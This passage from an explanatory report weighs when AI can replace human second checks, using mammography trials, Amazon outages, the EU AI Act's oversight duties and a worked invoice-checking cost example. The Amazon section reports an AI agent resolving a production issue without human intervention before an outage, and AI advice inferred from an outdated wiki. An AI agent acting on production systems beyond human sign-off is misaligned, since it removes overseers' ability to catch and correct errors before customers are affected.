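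The trial also introduced the AI and dropped most second readings at the same time. Its results support making both changes together, but they do not show that the second reader had stopped being useful, because two radiologists with AI might have found still more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist plus AI was non-inferior to two radiologists, finding 1.04 times as many cancers. AI alone was also non-inferior, at 0.98 times as many. That was a paired trial in which radiologists read the same images, so it does not show what would happen if a hospital stopped using radiologists to read them. The review advises against using its own pooled estimate from the three prospective studies, which addressed different questions.

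MASAI recruited women for 20 months, which is too short to show whether single readers stay vigilant after years of use. The radiologists probably read both groups' images, since the system assigned each woman separately at the same sites. If so, they kept practising without AI during the trial, which they would stop doing once every examination came with a score. All but two of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience (AJMC, 2026), but a hospital that adopts the arrangement will eventually depend on people who have never worked any other way. The hospital would be wise to keep tracking interval cancers and to have a second radiologist read a random sample of the low-risk examinations without the AI's score.

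### Whether companies have brought sign-off back

It is unclear whether Amazon restored human approval because of AI-related failures, as several news reports in 2026 described. In December 2025, an outage in one region affected AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Stack quotes a senior Amazon employee who told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention. Amazon blames a misconfigured access role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or with manual work, but confirms that it then introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule applies to access by agents.

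In this documented case, Amazon added a human check after an incident that involved an AI tool. Amazon does not say that it had previously removed such a check, so the case does not show a check being restored.

The evidence for a second story is weaker. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a *Financial Times* report that Amazon's retail division would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement, and in a later correction it again called reports of new approval rules false. Based on internal documents, The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary controls on about 335 important retail systems. These would be broader than a sign-off for AI-assisted work.

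Amazon says that in one retail incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A colleague who reviewed the change against the same wiki would probably have approved it. Restoring the sign-off would help only if the second engineer checked the change against another source, such as the live system's current settings.

### What the EU AI Act requires

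Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for assessing job applicants and people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, named in the article as automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

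Awareness alone is a weak remedy, as Bahner and colleagues found with students they had only warned. Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate or mention seeded errors, but a provider would struggle to demonstrate effective oversight without some such test. It also does not generally require a person to approve every output, because oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context. A firm could therefore replace blanket approval with a better check, but a high-risk system must still have effective human oversight.

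The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. "Separately" suggests an independent double check, but the Act does not say whether the second person may know the first person's answer. Its preamble says that automatic logs of the two verifications could be sufficient, but the nurses' double checks showed that such a record is weak evidence of independence.

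These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law. Ordinary invoice processing is not on the list, so the wholesaler's decision depends on its own costs and risks.

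### The invoice check reconsidered

In the invented example, the finance manager now wants to know whether he was right to release invoices under €10,000 automatically. The firm receives 20,000 such invoices a year, and comparing each one carefully costs €1, or €20,000 in total.

He names two harms. Ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong quantity, cost an average of €50 after recoveries, while forged changes of bank account cost €5,000. The warehouse turns out to have relied on the clerk's queries to learn about short deliveries, so it starts checking for them itself.

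For eight weeks, the clerk compares every invoice again while new software runs in parallel. An auditor rechecks the results, and together they find 13 ordinary mistakes in 3,200 invoices, or about 0.4%. At that rate, the firm can expect 80 mistakes a year, costing €4,000. The trial is much too small to measure how often forgery occurs, so the manager asks the firm's bank and insurer and settles on an estimate of two attempts a year, costing €10,000.

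In a seeded test, the clerk catches 80% of ordinary mistakes and 60% of forged accounts when she has enough time. The new software holds any invoice whose account number differs from the one used for the last payment, and the clerk then phones the supplier on a number from an old contract. These checks affect 1% of invoices, take ten minutes each and cost €1,000 a year. The software and the phone calls together catch 18 of 20 seeded forgeries.

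| Arrangement | Checking per year | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | €0 | €14,000 | €14,000 |
| Careful check of every invoice | €20,000 | €4,800 | €24,800 |
| Phone call when the account changes | €1,000 | €5,000 | €6,000 |
| Phone call plus a 5% random sample | €2,000 | €4,840 | €6,840 |

The manager was right that checking everything costs too much, but should not have removed the check without replacing it. The phone call's advantage does not depend on the exact catch rate. With 18 catches out of 20, the true rate could be as low as 68%. Even at that rate, the phone call arrangement would cost about €9,000 a year, well below the cost of having no check.

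The clerk checks a sample of about 80 invoices a month, which adds €840 a year to costs. The sample catches very few mistakes, but it is worth the money because it shows whether the AI is getting worse. Once the phone calls deal with forgery, checking every invoice for ordinary mistakes would be worth the cost only if more than 2.5% of invoices were wrong. The manager decides in advance that if the clerk finds two mistakes in one month, the firm will bring back the full check while it looks for the cause.

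At the present error rate, the sample will trigger the full check by chance about once every three years. If the error rate rises to 4%, the sample has a 73% chance of triggering it within a month and a 93% chance within two. These figures assume that she still catches 80% of mistakes, so the firm adds a few deliberate errors to the sample to test this.

He therefore replaces the check on small invoices with the phone calls and the sample. He keeps the full comparison for larger invoices, because a forged account on one costs far more. He begins with suppliers who regularly credit overpayments, assigns the supplier complaints to someone else, and authorizes the clerk to restore the full check herself.
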